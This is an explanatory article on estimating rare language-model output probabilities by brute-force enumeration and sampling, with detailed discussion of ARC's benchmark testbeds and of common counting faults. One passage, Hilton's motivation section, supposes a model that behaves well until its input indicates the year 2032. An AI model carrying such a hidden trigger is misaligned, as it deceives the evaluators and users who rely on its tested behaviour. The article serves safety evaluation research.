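# Computing reference probabilities of rare language model outputs by brute force

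## What a rare-output probability is and why a reference value is needed

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. When the model is run on inputs drawn at random from a fixed source, some continuations come up all the time, while others come up once in a million or once in a billion inputs. A rare-output probability is the exact frequency of one of these rare continuations over all the inputs the source can supply. AI safety researchers have recently developed methods for estimating such small frequencies using little compute, and to test these methods they need cases where they already know the right answer. For a small enough model, they can get that answer, or a close approximation, by brute force. In practice, they have run the model on about four billion inputs and counted how often the continuation appears.

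### From an input to a single token

The models are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, and they operate on tokens. A token is a short string of characters, such as a word or part of one, and the vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens a model has. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, an undergraduate thesis at Harvard, divides the computation into three phases. First, a table converts each input token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the width of the model. Then each layer updates these vectors, first by moving information between positions in the text and then by transforming the vector at each position separately. Finally, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. One run from input to logits is a forward pass, and researchers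 in this area measure nearly all their computation in forward passes.

A chatbot normally turns the logits into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours tokens with high logits. At temperature 0, the model always picks the token with the largest logit, called its argmax output.

So at temperature 0 the input settles the output, and chance enters only through the choice of input. Take a model M, a target token t and an input distribution D, meaning a formal recipe that fixes the probability of every possible input. The quantity of interest is then

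Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D, which equals the sum of D(x) over all inputs x whose argmax output is t.

A rare-output probability depends on the model, the output token and the input distribution. The same token in the same model can be common under one input distribution and extremely rare under another, so a published value means little without an exact description of how the inputs were generated.

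A probability as low as 10⁻⁷ does not mean that a token is unusual. The probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary add up to 1, so with the 48,262-token vocabulary of the standard experiments, the average is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Common tokens presumably account for most of the total, which would put a typical token's probability well below the average.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) instead holds the user's query fixed and estimates how often repeated random completions are harmful. This quantity is easy to confuse with the one defined above, but a reference value for one cannot be used for the other. The two are not deeply different, though. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the research behind the standard experiments, Hilton (2025) pointed out that a model's random draws can always be treated as extra random bits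 in its input.

### Why anyone wants numbers this small

A harmless token that a model outputs once in a hundred million inputs, such as "tree", stands in for a catastrophic output that would be unacceptable even once. The probability of such an output matters because developers test a model on far fewer inputs than it will receive in use. Angell and colleagues observe that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. At a billion queries a day, an output with a probability of one in a billion per query would appear about once a day, and an evaluation on a hundred thousand inputs would almost certainly have missed it.

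Hilton gave more weight to a different reason, which is that a failure that is rare on the inputs a developer tests can become common on the inputs the model receives later, whether because an attacker picks them or because the world has changed. His example was a model that behaves well until its input indicates that the year is 2032. A tester could try to write documents convincing enough to trigger the bad behaviour, but might well fail, since one wrong detail could give the test away. The tester could instead randomise the details they can't get right, such as who is president, so that a few of the inputs are convincing by luck, and then estimate the probability of the bad output under that deliberately broad distribution. This only works if someone can measure a tiny probability. Hilton was also asked at the talk why the probability under a plain distribution should be informative about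 an adversarial one. He conceded that the approach has the same difficulty as adversarial training, since someone must still think of a distribution broad enough to contain the trigger.

Most of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group in Berkeley, California, where Hilton works and Wu was a visiting researcher. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that a developer with a good estimate of a rare output's probability could also train the model to lower that probability.

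### Why the answer has to be known in advance

If an estimator reports a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁸ for some token, the result is hard to check. Sampling would take hundreds of millions of forward passes to produce even a handful of cases, and if that were practical, the estimator would hardly be needed. For a large commercial model, the check may be infeasible. Researchers therefore use tiny models, where they can do the large calculation once. Hilton described this amount of computation as acceptable because the setting is a toy, and stressed that the estimate itself must use far less compute.

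The brute-force calculation produces a reference probability, the value that graders treat as correct when they score an estimator. Papers in the area mostly call this value "ground truth". That term is slightly too strong, because a value that comes from counting random inputs has its own error, which is large at the rarest end of the usual range.

Without reference values, some serious faults in estimation methods would go unnoticed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) plots the estimates of several methods against reference values, token by token. One family of methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest targets, which a user with no reference would take as good news. Another method never returned zero but overestimated the probabilities, and the excess grew as the targets became rarer.

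### The standard testbeds

Nearly all of this grading has used the experiments in Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). They paired each of three models with each of eight input distributions, giving 24 model-distribution pairs, or testbeds. Parulekar and Liu reused the models, distributions and reference values unchanged, so any flaw in the reference values affects both papers.

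The models are transformers from TransformerLens, a public software library for interpretability research. Each has a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and was trained on a mixture of web pages and Python code. They have one, two and four layers, while commercial models can have over a hundred.

The input distributions produce sequences of 21 to 34 tokens, with the token at each position drawn independently of the others. The hex distribution draws tokens made only of hexadecimal characters, weighted by how often each occurs in long random hexadecimal strings. Its inputs are 33 tokens long and contain text like "aa5acbf6aad4". The icl distribution (for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt) has a fixed frame with gaps, as in "A for American R for Return C for crack" and so on through nine letters. A random word or word fragment starting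 with the right letter fills each gap. The last letter is random, and the model must supply what follows its "for". The other six distributions imitate the token frequencies of Python code, English, Spanish or shouted text in capitals, but their inputs are gibberish because the tokens are drawn independently.

Drawing tokens independently is a real restriction, as ARC acknowledges. But it makes the probability of any input the product of its tokens' probabilities, and sampling a new input takes almost no compute. Wu and Hilton developed their estimators on four of the distributions and finalized them before using the other four, to guard against tuning the methods to the test distributions.

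For each distribution, the test used 256 target tokens chosen at random from those with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The reference run therefore determined which tokens were eligible for the test and supplied the values used for scoring. Each estimator was limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) forward passes, while the reference run took 2³² (about 4.3 billion), or about 65,536 times as many.

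Four estimators competed:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) draws inputs from an altered distribution in which tokens that raise the target's logit are likelier, each position on its own, and then reweights every hit to undo the alteration.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) does the same with a random walk through whole inputs, so that it can exploit tokens that matter only in combination.
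- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the model's last internal vector into two parts for each of n sampled inputs, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part to get n² synthetic cases.
- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the largest logit and reads the probability from its tail.

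Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD, which was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. ARC reasonably doesn't conclude from this that importance sampling is the better approach, because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the target. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, which is easy to run and practically impossible to reverse. No search will find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. We can't learn much about such cases from a ranking on 24 small testbeds.

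These testbeds also contain nothing dangerous. ARC concedes that if a single token were the worry, a filter could block it, and that the behaviours people fear involve long stretches of generated text or action in the outside world. Parulekar and Liu are likewise motivated by rare failures of deployed models, but claim results only for the benchmark.

### Why the obvious method fails on a small budget

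The most direct way to estimate the probability is naive sampling, which draws n inputs from the distribution, runs the model on each, and reports the share that are hits, meaning inputs on which the target token is the argmax output. Wu and Hilton describe it as bad at detecting probabilities below 1/n. With the estimators' budget of 65,536 inputs, a target of probability 10⁻⁷ has an expected 0.0066 hits, so about 993 runs in 1,000 return zero. At 10⁻⁹, only about one run in 15,000 finds a hit.

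The usual summary, that such a run would almost never give a non-zero estimate, is less accurate near the top of the range. At a probability of exactly 10⁻⁵, the expected number of hits is 0.66 and the chance of at least one is 48%. If the targets were spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, roughly 6% of them would get a hit. But their estimates would be too high, because the smallest non-zero estimate from 65,536 samples is 1/65,536, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is higher than every target in the test. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁸ that got a hit would be estimated at 1,500 times its true probability or more.

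So naive sampling effectively returns either zero or an estimate that is too high, and neither shows where in the range a token's probability falls. Wu makes the same point about even smaller probabilities, noting that a sample mean of zero cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. For that reason, the experiments use the best possible constant guess in place of naive sampling.

### Two ways to get the reference, and what drives the cost of each

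Because the probability is defined as a sum over inputs, one can compute it by running the model on every possible input and adding up the probabilities of those that give the target token. This method, exhaustive enumeration, is exact apart from rounding error, and unlike sampling, it can show that a token's probability is zero. The other way to get a reference value is naive sampling with enough samples that rare tokens appear.

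Enumeration takes one forward pass per possible input regardless of how rare the output is, whereas sampling needs more passes for rarer outputs. Suppose an input consists of two tokens, each drawn independently and uniformly from a list of 1,000. Enumerating all one million possible inputs takes a million forward passes and gives the exact probability of any output token, whether it appears for half of the inputs or for just one. Sampling finds the first token almost immediately. The second has a probability of 10⁻⁶, so getting an expected ten hits takes ten million draws, ten times as many passes as enumeration, and still gives only an approximate probability.

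If the input grows to 30 tokens and nothing else changes, enumeration needs 10⁹⁰ passes, which is infeasible. Sampling still needs ten million draws for a target with a probability of 10⁻⁶. The number of passes for enumeration depends only on the number of possible inputs, while the number of draws for sampling depends only on the output's probability and grows in inverse proportion to it.

The standard testbeds have inputs of 21 to 34 tokens, which is far too long to enumerate every possible input, so their reference values were estimated from 2³² forward passes on randomly drawn inputs.

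## Exact calculation by running every possible input

Exhaustive enumeration applies the definition of a rare-output probability directly. If the input distribution D allows only finitely many inputs, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Start a running total at zero for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Take the next input x on the list of possible inputs and work out its probability D(x). When the positions are independent, this is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
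3. Run the model on x and find the token with the largest logit.
4. Add D(x) to that token's total.
5. Return to step 2 until the list is empty.

Each total then equals the probability that the model outputs that token, so a single enumeration gives reference values for the whole vocabulary. The totals should add up to 1. If they don't, the list of inputs has gaps or repeats, or the token probabilities at some input position are wrong. This check can't catch a mistake in running the model, because a wrong argmax only moves an input's probability from one token's total to another's.

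### A case with sixteen inputs

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, a, b, c and d, with probabilities 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, and each input is two tokens drawn independently. The table shows an invented model's output on each of the 16 inputs, with the input's probability in brackets.

| First token | Second token a | Second token b | Second token c | Second token d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
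| a | a (0.81) | b (0.081) | a (0.0081) | c (0.0009) |
| b | a (0.081) | b (0.0081) | a (0.00081) | a (0.00009) |
| c | b (0.0081) | a (0.00081) | c (0.000081) | a (0.000009) |
| d | a (0.0009) | b (0.00009) | c (0.000009) | d (0.000001) |

Sixteen forward passes give totals of 0.901719 for a, 0.09729 for b, 0.00099 for c and 0.000001 for d, which add up to 1. The model outputs d only when both input tokens are d, which has a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁶.

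One input in sixteen gives d, so counting inputs instead of adding up their probabilities would give 0.0625, which is 62,500 times too high. Counting only works when all inputs are equally likely.

The result is exact except for rounding error. Storing a probability such as 0.001 in double precision introduces an error of only about one part in 10¹⁶. Rounding inside the model matters more, because it can decide which of two nearly tied logits is larger. Enumeration therefore gives the exact probability for a model running in a particular number format. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) distinguishes the floating-point model from the ideal model in real numbers. It states error bounds that would connect the two but leaves proving them to future work. The ideal model mostly doesn't matter for grading an estimator, as long as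 the estimator and the enumeration run the model in the same format.

### How many inputs there are

If an input has k free positions and each can hold any of v tokens, there are vᵏ possible inputs. The next table shows how this number grows with k for the 48,262-token vocabulary of the standard models, and compares it with the 2³² (4.29 billion) forward passes in the published reference runs.

| Free positions | Inputs with the full vocabulary | Most candidates per position within 2³² inputs |
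|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,262 | all 48,262 |
| 2 | 2.33 × 10⁹ | all 48,262 |
| 3 | 1.12 × 10¹⁴ | 1,625 |
| 4 | 5.43 × 10¹⁸ | 256 |
| 8 | 2.94 × 10³⁷ | 16 |
| 16 | 8.7 × 10⁷⁴ | 4 |
| 32 | 7.5 × 10¹⁴⁹ | 2 |

Two free tokens need 54% of the budget. Three need about 26,000 times the budget.

A testbed with two free tokens and any fixed text in the other positions would be practical. It could also contain outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, the range that interests graders. If all pairs of tokens were equally likely, each would have a probability of 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the outputs in this range would be the tokens that the model outputs on between 3 and about 23,000 of the 2.33 billion inputs. With one equally likely free token, no output would fall in this range, because even an output that appears for a single input would have a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Unequal token probabilities can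 make an output rare in a much smaller space, as the sixteen-input case shows.

Such a testbed would also be a good check on a sampling program. Someone could run the program on it and see whether the sampled values are as close to the exact ones as they should be.

Longer inputs are feasible if each free position has only a few candidates. Among the standard testbeds, the icl distribution of Wu and Hilton comes closest to this. Of its 29 tokens, only the nine word slots and the random letter near the end vary. With c candidate words per slot and 26 letters, there are 26 × c⁹ inputs. Eight candidates give 3.5 billion inputs, or 81% of the 2³² budget, and nine give 10.1 billion, more than twice the budget. Overlooking the random letter would wrongly suggest that eleven candidates fit.

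Cutting the word lists to eight changes the input distribution, though, so the results would not be reference values for the published version of icl, and every estimator would have to be run again on the narrow version. If each slot in the original had just 100 possible words, full enumeration would take 2.6 × 10¹⁹ runs, about six billion times the published reference run. Enumeration is even less feasible for the other testbeds because most of their positions are free. Even with two candidates at each of 33 positions, the length of a hex input, there would be 2³³ inputs.

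### Reusing the work on shared prefixes

Enumerating every input doesn't require a full forward pass for each one. In these transformers, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the internal vectors at the first 28 positions of an input don't depend on the 29th token. A program can compute those vectors once, store the parts that later positions need (the key-value cache), and reuse them for every input that begins with the same 28 tokens.

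The possible inputs form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the program only has to process each node once. With v possible tokens at each of k positions, processing every input from scratch takes k × vᵏ position updates. The tree has v + v² + … + vᵏ nodes, which is less than vᵏ × v/(v − 1), so for large v, using the tree reduces the number of updates by a factor close to k.

Going through the tree depth-first saves memory, because the program finishes one branch before starting the next and only has to store the vectors along the current branch. Going level by level would require storing vectors for billions of prefixes. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) describes a similar depth-first tree for reusing the key-value cache, but its branches are the possible answers to a classification question instead of the possible inputs.

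In the narrow icl case with eight words per slot, nearly all the nodes are in the last two positions, the random letter and the final "for". The tree therefore needs about 2.05 position updates per input instead of 29, a 14-fold reduction. The number of multiplications falls by less, because the model still has to turn the last vector of every input into 48,262 logits, which takes 512 × 48,262, or about 25 million, multiplications. If the layers have the usual proportions, one layer takes about 3 million multiplications per position. Running each input from scratch then takes a little under four times as many multiplications as enumeration in the one-layer model, and a little under eight times as many in the four-layer model.

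Random sampling can't save work this way, since two random inputs rarely share a long prefix. But the saving allows only slightly more words per slot. With the same amount of arithmetic as 2³² full passes, enumeration could cover nine words per slot instead of eight for the one-layer model, and ten for the four-layer model.

### Small transformers that researchers have enumerated

In the clearest published case, Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, identical except for their random seeds, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. These models are smaller than those in the standard testbeds, with one layer, one attention head and a width of 32. The vocabulary has 64 tokens, so the researchers ran every model on all 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. That took 2.5 billion model runs, a little more than half as many as in a published reference computation for a single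 testbed.

The models' average accuracy was 0.9992, so an average model was wrong on about 13,000 of its 16.8 million inputs. Training had used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs, so the accuracy mostly reflects inputs that were not used in training.

The researchers wanted the exact accuracy so they could grade methods that need less computation, much as others use reference probabilities. Each of these methods uses some understanding of how the model works to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy without running every input. The researchers divided each bound by the exact accuracy and compared that ratio with the amount of computation the method needed. They estimated that brute force took about 2⁴⁷ floating-point operations. A method that decomposes the attention head took about 2²⁵ and proved an average accuracy of at least 0.953.

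This is a respectable bound on accuracy, but it would be a poor way to get the probability of a rare event. It only shows that the model's error rate is at most 4.7%, which is nearly 60 times the true rate of 0.08%.

Gross and colleagues considered brute force feasible only for inputs of up to four tokens. They did all of their work on ordinary processors in under 1,000 hours of processor time, so someone with graphics cards could go further. A fifth token would bring the count to 1.07 billion inputs per model, still below 2³². They also trained models on 5, 10 and 20 integers, whose accuracy they estimated by importance sampling. Brute force on 20 integers would have taken about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which they estimated to be 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The testbeds for rare outputs also switch from exact reference values to estimates for longer inputs.

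They planned to extend the approach to one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, where the model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. Enumeration is even easier here because a divisor of 113 gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, about a quarter of the number that a single free token gives in the standard vocabulary.

Testing on random inputs can't replace an exhaustive check for whether a model ever fails. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines transformers with a restricted architecture, which researchers can convert into readable Python code. Some of these programs got every sequence right on a sampled test set, yet a formal verifier still found inputs on which they failed. The verifier needed so much computation that it could only check small sets of possible inputs.

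### Enumerating only the most probable inputs

When there are too many inputs to run them all, we can run only the most probable ones and bound the contribution of the rest. If the inputs we run have total probability m, and those among them that produce the target token have total probability L, then the target's true probability is between L and L + (1 − m), because anywhere from none to all of the remaining inputs could produce it.

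These bounds are guaranteed, but for rare outputs they are usually too wide to be useful. In the sixteen-input case, the nine inputs that don't contain d cover 99.8% of the probability, but running them only narrows the probability of outputting d to between 0 and 0.002. Running 15 of the 16 inputs narrows it to between 0 and 10⁻⁶, and the lower bound stays at zero until the last input is run. In general, to determine a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10%, the shortened list must cover all but about 10⁻¹⁰ of the input distribution.

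Exact calculation is infeasible for long inputs. Suppose an input has 30 independent positions, and the most common token at each has a probability of 5%. The most probable input then has a probability of about 10⁻³⁹, so running even the 2³² most probable inputs would cover less than 10⁻²⁹ of the distribution.

*BEAVER* (2025) applies the same bookkeeping to text that a language model generates. The method builds a tree of partial responses, tracks the ones it has not yet resolved, and computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a response meets a given condition. The bookkeeping suits generated text better than independent random input tokens, whose probability is spread over a very large number of sequences. This holds at least for prompts where a few likely responses have most of the probability.

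Truncation is more useful when combined with sampling. One can enumerate the most likely inputs exactly and draw random inputs only from the rest. If q is the share of hits among the rest, the target's probability is L + (1 − m)q. When the shortened list covers 99% of the probability, hits outside it turn up 100 times as often as they would in plain sampling. This would suit a distribution with a few very common inputs and a long tail. None of the standard testbeds has such a distribution.

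### Sampling the prefix and enumerating the last token

One can also draw every token but the last at random and then try every possible last token. For a random prefix u, let h(u) be the total probability of the last tokens that make the model output the target when they follow u. The estimate is the average of h(u) over n random prefixes. This method, called conditional Monte Carlo, is correct on average because the mean of h over all prefixes is the target's probability p.

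The variance of a single random input, which is either a hit or not, is p(1 − p). It splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = E[h(1 − h)] + Var(h)

The first part of the variance comes from the random choice of the last token, and the second from the random choice of prefix. Enumerating the last token removes the first part, so the variance of the estimate is Var(h)/n. This is never more than the variance of an estimate from n plain samples.

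How much of the variance goes away depends on how hits are distributed. Let r be the chance that a hit remains a hit after a fresh random draw of its last token. The mean of h² is the probability that two inputs with the same prefix and separately drawn last tokens are both hits, and this equals p × r. The variances are therefore

plain sampling with n inputs: p(1 − p)/n

conditional Monte Carlo with n prefixes: p(r − p)/n

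For a rare output, the variance falls by a factor of about 1/r. If the prefix alone decides the output, r is 1 and the variance doesn't fall. This is always the case for two of the standard distributions, because every colon input ends in a colon and every icl input ends in "for". For icl, one could instead enumerate the random letter before the final "for", but there are only 26 possibilities.

The comparison above also favors enumeration too much, because each prefix now takes 48,262 runs. With the same number of runs, plain sampling would have a variance of p(1 − p)/(48,262 n). If all last tokens are equally likely, r is at least 1/48,262, because the fresh draw sometimes gives the same token again. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, enumerating the last token therefore reduces the variance by at most 0.005% compared with the same number of plain samples. The only real benefit is that each run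 takes less computation because the prefix is shared. If hits cluster on certain prefixes, r is higher, and plain sampling can easily be more efficient.

Conditional Monte Carlo helps most when an output is rare because the last token that triggers it is rare. For example, if the model outputs the target exactly when the last token is one with probability 10⁻⁸, then every prefix has h = 10⁻⁸, and a single prefix with 48,262 runs gives the exact answer. Plain sampling would need a billion inputs for an expected ten hits. One can test whether the last token is responsible by taking the hits from a trial sampling run, redrawing their last tokens, and counting how many are still hits.

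*Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) develops a related method for text that a model generates. It splits the quantity of interest into one contribution per generated token and replaces each contribution with its average over all possible next tokens. This averaging takes almost no extra computation, because a forward pass already gives the probability of every next token. In the brute-force calculation, the enumerated token is part of the input, so each candidate needs its own run.

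They also show that averaging at every position can increase the variance, since errors that cancelled in the original sum may no longer cancel. They correct for this by mixing the new estimate with the old one in the best proportion. In their rare-event experiment, the method lowered the variance of an importance-sampling estimator by a median of 12%, which they equate to about 900,000 additional generations. This saving is useful but far too small to make an infeasible reference calculation feasible.

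### Whether a cleverer exact method could exist

All of these methods still run the model on one input after another. An exact method that counted hits without visiting every input would be far better, but complexity theory makes a general one unlikely. The relevant class of problems, #P, consists of counting solutions that are easy to check, such as the number of ways to make a logical formula true. An efficient algorithm for any of the hardest problems in the class, known as #P-complete problems, would give efficient algorithms for the whole class, and nobody has found one.

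*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting the inputs on which a neural network violates a given property is #P-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose violating inputs correspond one-to-one with the formula's solutions. A program that could count violations efficiently could therefore also count solutions efficiently.

The problem is also hard for simpler networks. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) contains a similar proof for networks whose inputs and activations are all either 1 or −1, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) has one for very narrow networks. According to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), the problem is #P-complete even for a perceptron, which just compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold.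 These results cover equally likely inputs, which are a special case of the general problem, where inputs can have unequal probabilities. Transformers contain such networks, so it would be surprising if they were easier.

These worst-case results reveal little about any particular trained model. They concern networks built to encode a hard puzzle, and they describe how the difficulty grows as inputs get longer. They don't rule out enumerating every combination of two free tokens, or finding a shortcut for a model with a simple structure.

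Marzari and colleagues give an exact method that can save work when whole blocks of inputs give the same result. It uses a verification program to check whether a block contains any violations and whether it contains any non-violations. If the block contains only one kind, all its inputs are counted at once. Otherwise the method splits the block in half and repeats the checks on each half. In their small example, it finds 8,951 violations among 10,201 inputs. They report that the method becomes intractable even for moderately large networks. Applying it to language models would also require a verifier that can prove properties of whole blocks of token sequences.

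Estimation can be easy even when exact counting is hard, as the earlier hash function example shows. In response to their own hardness result, Marzari and colleagues proposed a randomised method that gives probabilistic guarantees on the count, and tested it on a network for avoiding aircraft collisions.

These results do matter for reference values when we need to tell a probability of zero from a very small one. For neural networks in general, deciding whether any violating input exists is already NP-complete, so again there is no known efficient method. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that for some common classes of transformer, no algorithm can decide whether any input gets a positive answer if inputs can be arbitrarily long. The question becomes decidable when inputs have a maximum length or the model uses fixed-width arithmetic. Both conditions hold for the models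 here, so enumeration would eventually finish, though perhaps not in a useful amount of time. Sampling can't tell zero from a very small probability either. Wu and Hilton leave out of their plots all tokens that never appeared in the 2³² samples, and some of those tokens may have a probability of 10⁻¹¹ while others are impossible.

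## Estimating the probabilities from billions of random inputs

Wu and Hilton computed their reference probabilities from 2³² random inputs per testbed. Their paper gives few other details of the runs, omitting how they divided them into batches, how they seeded the random number generator and which intermediate results they kept, though Wu points to a public repository with the code. The steps below are the usual way to do such a run, and ARC's program may differ.

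1. Set up a counter, starting at zero, for each of the 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary.
2. Draw a batch of inputs. At each free position, pick a token at random according to the probabilities for that position. Fill in any fixed tokens, and put the start token, which marks the beginning of a text, in front.
3. Run the model on the batch and keep the logits at the last position.
4. Find the argmax token for each input and add 1 to its counter.
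5. Go back to step 2 until the model has processed 2³² inputs.
6. Divide every counter by 2³².

With batches of 65,536 inputs, the loop runs 65,536 times, and each batch is as large as an estimator's whole budget.

Sampling adds 1 to the total where enumeration adds the input's probability D(x), because likely inputs already turn up more often. In the sixteen-input case above, the program would draw "a a" about 81% of the time and "d d", the only input that produces d, about 4,295 times in 2³² draws.

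The 48,262 counters take 386 kilobytes as 64-bit integers. Recording the argmax token of every input would take 8.6 gigabytes, and recording every 33-token input would take about 283 gigabytes. Keeping only the counters saves this storage but makes some faults impossible to trace later.

### One run for the whole vocabulary

As with enumeration, a single run gives values for all 48,262 tokens, because each forward pass is a hit for one token and a miss for all the others. Separate runs for each of 256 target tokens would take 1.1 trillion passes per testbed without making any value more accurate.

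The importance sampling methods can't share work in this way, because they search for inputs that produce one particular target. At 65,536 passes per target, 256 targets take 16.8 million passes, which is 1/256 of the reference run. Each additional target requires another 65,536 passes from the estimator but none from the reference run, so it is worth grading the estimator on many targets once the reference run exists.

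A new model or a new input distribution does need a new run. The 24 standard testbeds therefore took about 103 billion forward passes.

The standard experiments don't seem to use the model's outputs at earlier positions. Since information in these transformers moves only forwards, a run on 33-token inputs also computes the outputs for the first 32 tokens, the first 31 and so on. For hex, where every position has the same kind of token, a program could count the argmax tokens at all positions and get reference values for 33 input lengths from one run. Based on the earlier multiplication counts for the layers and the logits, this would take roughly seven times as many multiplications as the ordinary run for the one-layer model and three times as many for the four-layer model. The sampling errors at neighbouring lengths would be correlated, though, because the inputs overlap.

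### Choosing the targets

Wu and Hilton's target range of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ corresponds to counts of 5 to 42,949 hits. Four hits would give 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, just below the range, so the smallest possible reference value is 5/2³², or 1.16 × 10⁻⁹. The next two are 1.40 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.63 × 10⁻⁹. Many of the rarest tokens will therefore share a reference value, and they will line up in columns when estimates are plotted against reference values.

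Wu attributes the range to the estimators' budget of 2¹⁶ passes. That is too few for naive sampling, but it gives QLD 2³² synthetic cases, enough to produce some hits even at a probability of 10⁻⁹. The reference run has the same number of real cases, so at 10⁻⁹ both should average 4.3 hits, though for QLD this is true only if its independence assumption holds.

The reference run also limits how small a probability the test can cover. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the expected number of hits is 0.43, so most tokens that rare would have a count of zero.

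Because the 256 targets were drawn uniformly from the eligible tokens, they are spread across the probability range roughly as those tokens are. If a testbed has ten times as many tokens near 10⁻⁹ as near 10⁻⁶, the targets will have roughly the same ratio, and the average score will mostly reflect the targets with the fewest hits. Drawing the same number of targets from each tenfold band of probability would test the whole range more evenly, but the targets would no longer represent the testbed's own mix of rare tokens.

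Some testbeds have fewer than 256 eligible tokens. For the hex distribution, only 159 tokens qualified on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer model. This may be because larger models assign more probability to further hexadecimal characters after a long hexadecimal string, so few other tokens are ever the top prediction. If the test used all the eligible tokens in those two cases, it had 5,926 targets in total instead of 6,144.

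Whether a token near the lower limit is eligible depends partly on luck. For example, a token with a true probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ has an expected 3.4 hits, and it is eligible if it gets five or more.

### What the plot of token probabilities leaves out

Wu and Hilton also plot the measured token probabilities of each testbed, sorted by size. The number of eligible tokens is the horizontal distance between the points where the curve crosses 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The plot omits tokens with no hits, so the lowest probability it can show is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to a single hit.

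A token with a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰ has a 65% chance of getting no hits and being missing from the plot. The lower end of the curve is also a staircase, because counts are whole numbers. The drop from two hits to one halves the plotted probability, even if the true probabilities of the tokens on either side of the step are nearly equal.

We can still estimate the total probability of the missing tokens. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard formula in statistics, is about the number of tokens seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs. If 2,000 tokens had one hit each, the unseen tokens would together have a probability of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁷. The formula doesn't give each token's probability, but readers can use it to work out how much probability the plot omits, so the number of tokens seen once is worth publishing.

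### Faults in the counting

A run with a fault in it rarely crashes. It usually finishes and produces 48,262 plausible numbers.

Counts over 2³² inputs can overflow 32-bit integers. A signed 32-bit integer, a common format for whole numbers, can't go above 2,147,483,647. If a single token wins more than half of the inputs, its counter wraps round to a negative number, so that 3 billion hits become −1,294,967,296. A 32-bit counter for the number of inputs wraps to exactly zero at 2³², and the final division then fails or gives infinite probabilities. These errors are easy to spot, and 64-bit integers prevent them.

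Errors in floating-point counters are harder to notice. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can't represent every whole number above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 rounds back to 16,777,216, so the counter stops there. In a run of 2³² inputs, every token with a true probability above 1/256 would come out at exactly 1/256. This mistake is easy to make because PyTorch, the library TransformerLens is built on, uses 32-bit floats by default for a new array of zeros. If the program adds up the hits in each batch before adding them to the counter, the counter keeps growing past 2²⁴ but loses small amounts to rounding.

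No target has more than 42,949 hits, so neither fault affects a target's own counter. But a fault in another token's counter distorts the target's estimated probability if the program divides by the sum of the counters instead of by 2³². If one token wins 60% of the inputs and its counter sticks at 1/256 of the run, the counters add up to only about 40% of the inputs, and every other probability comes out about 2.5 times too high. To check for this, the program can add up all the counters in 64-bit integers and confirm that the sum is exactly 2³².

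The same format causes larger errors in an enumeration program, which adds up tiny probabilities. If the input has two free tokens and all inputs are equally likely, each input has a probability of 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a running total in 32-bit floats would stop growing at 0.0078.

### Faults in the random inputs

To draw a token, a program typically lays the token probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, picks a random point on the line, and takes the token whose stretch contains the point. But generators of 32-bit floats commonly produce only multiples of 2⁻²⁴, which are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁸ has a stretch about one sixth as long as that gap, so the program never draws it unless one of these multiples falls in its stretch, in which case it draws the token about six times too often.

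A run on 33-token inputs draws about 142 billion tokens. If every position uses the same probabilities, a token with a probability of 10⁻⁸ should appear about 1,400 times, but with this fault it appears either never or about 8,400 times. If an output is rare because it depends on such a token, its count, and therefore its reference probability, will be wrong by the same factor.

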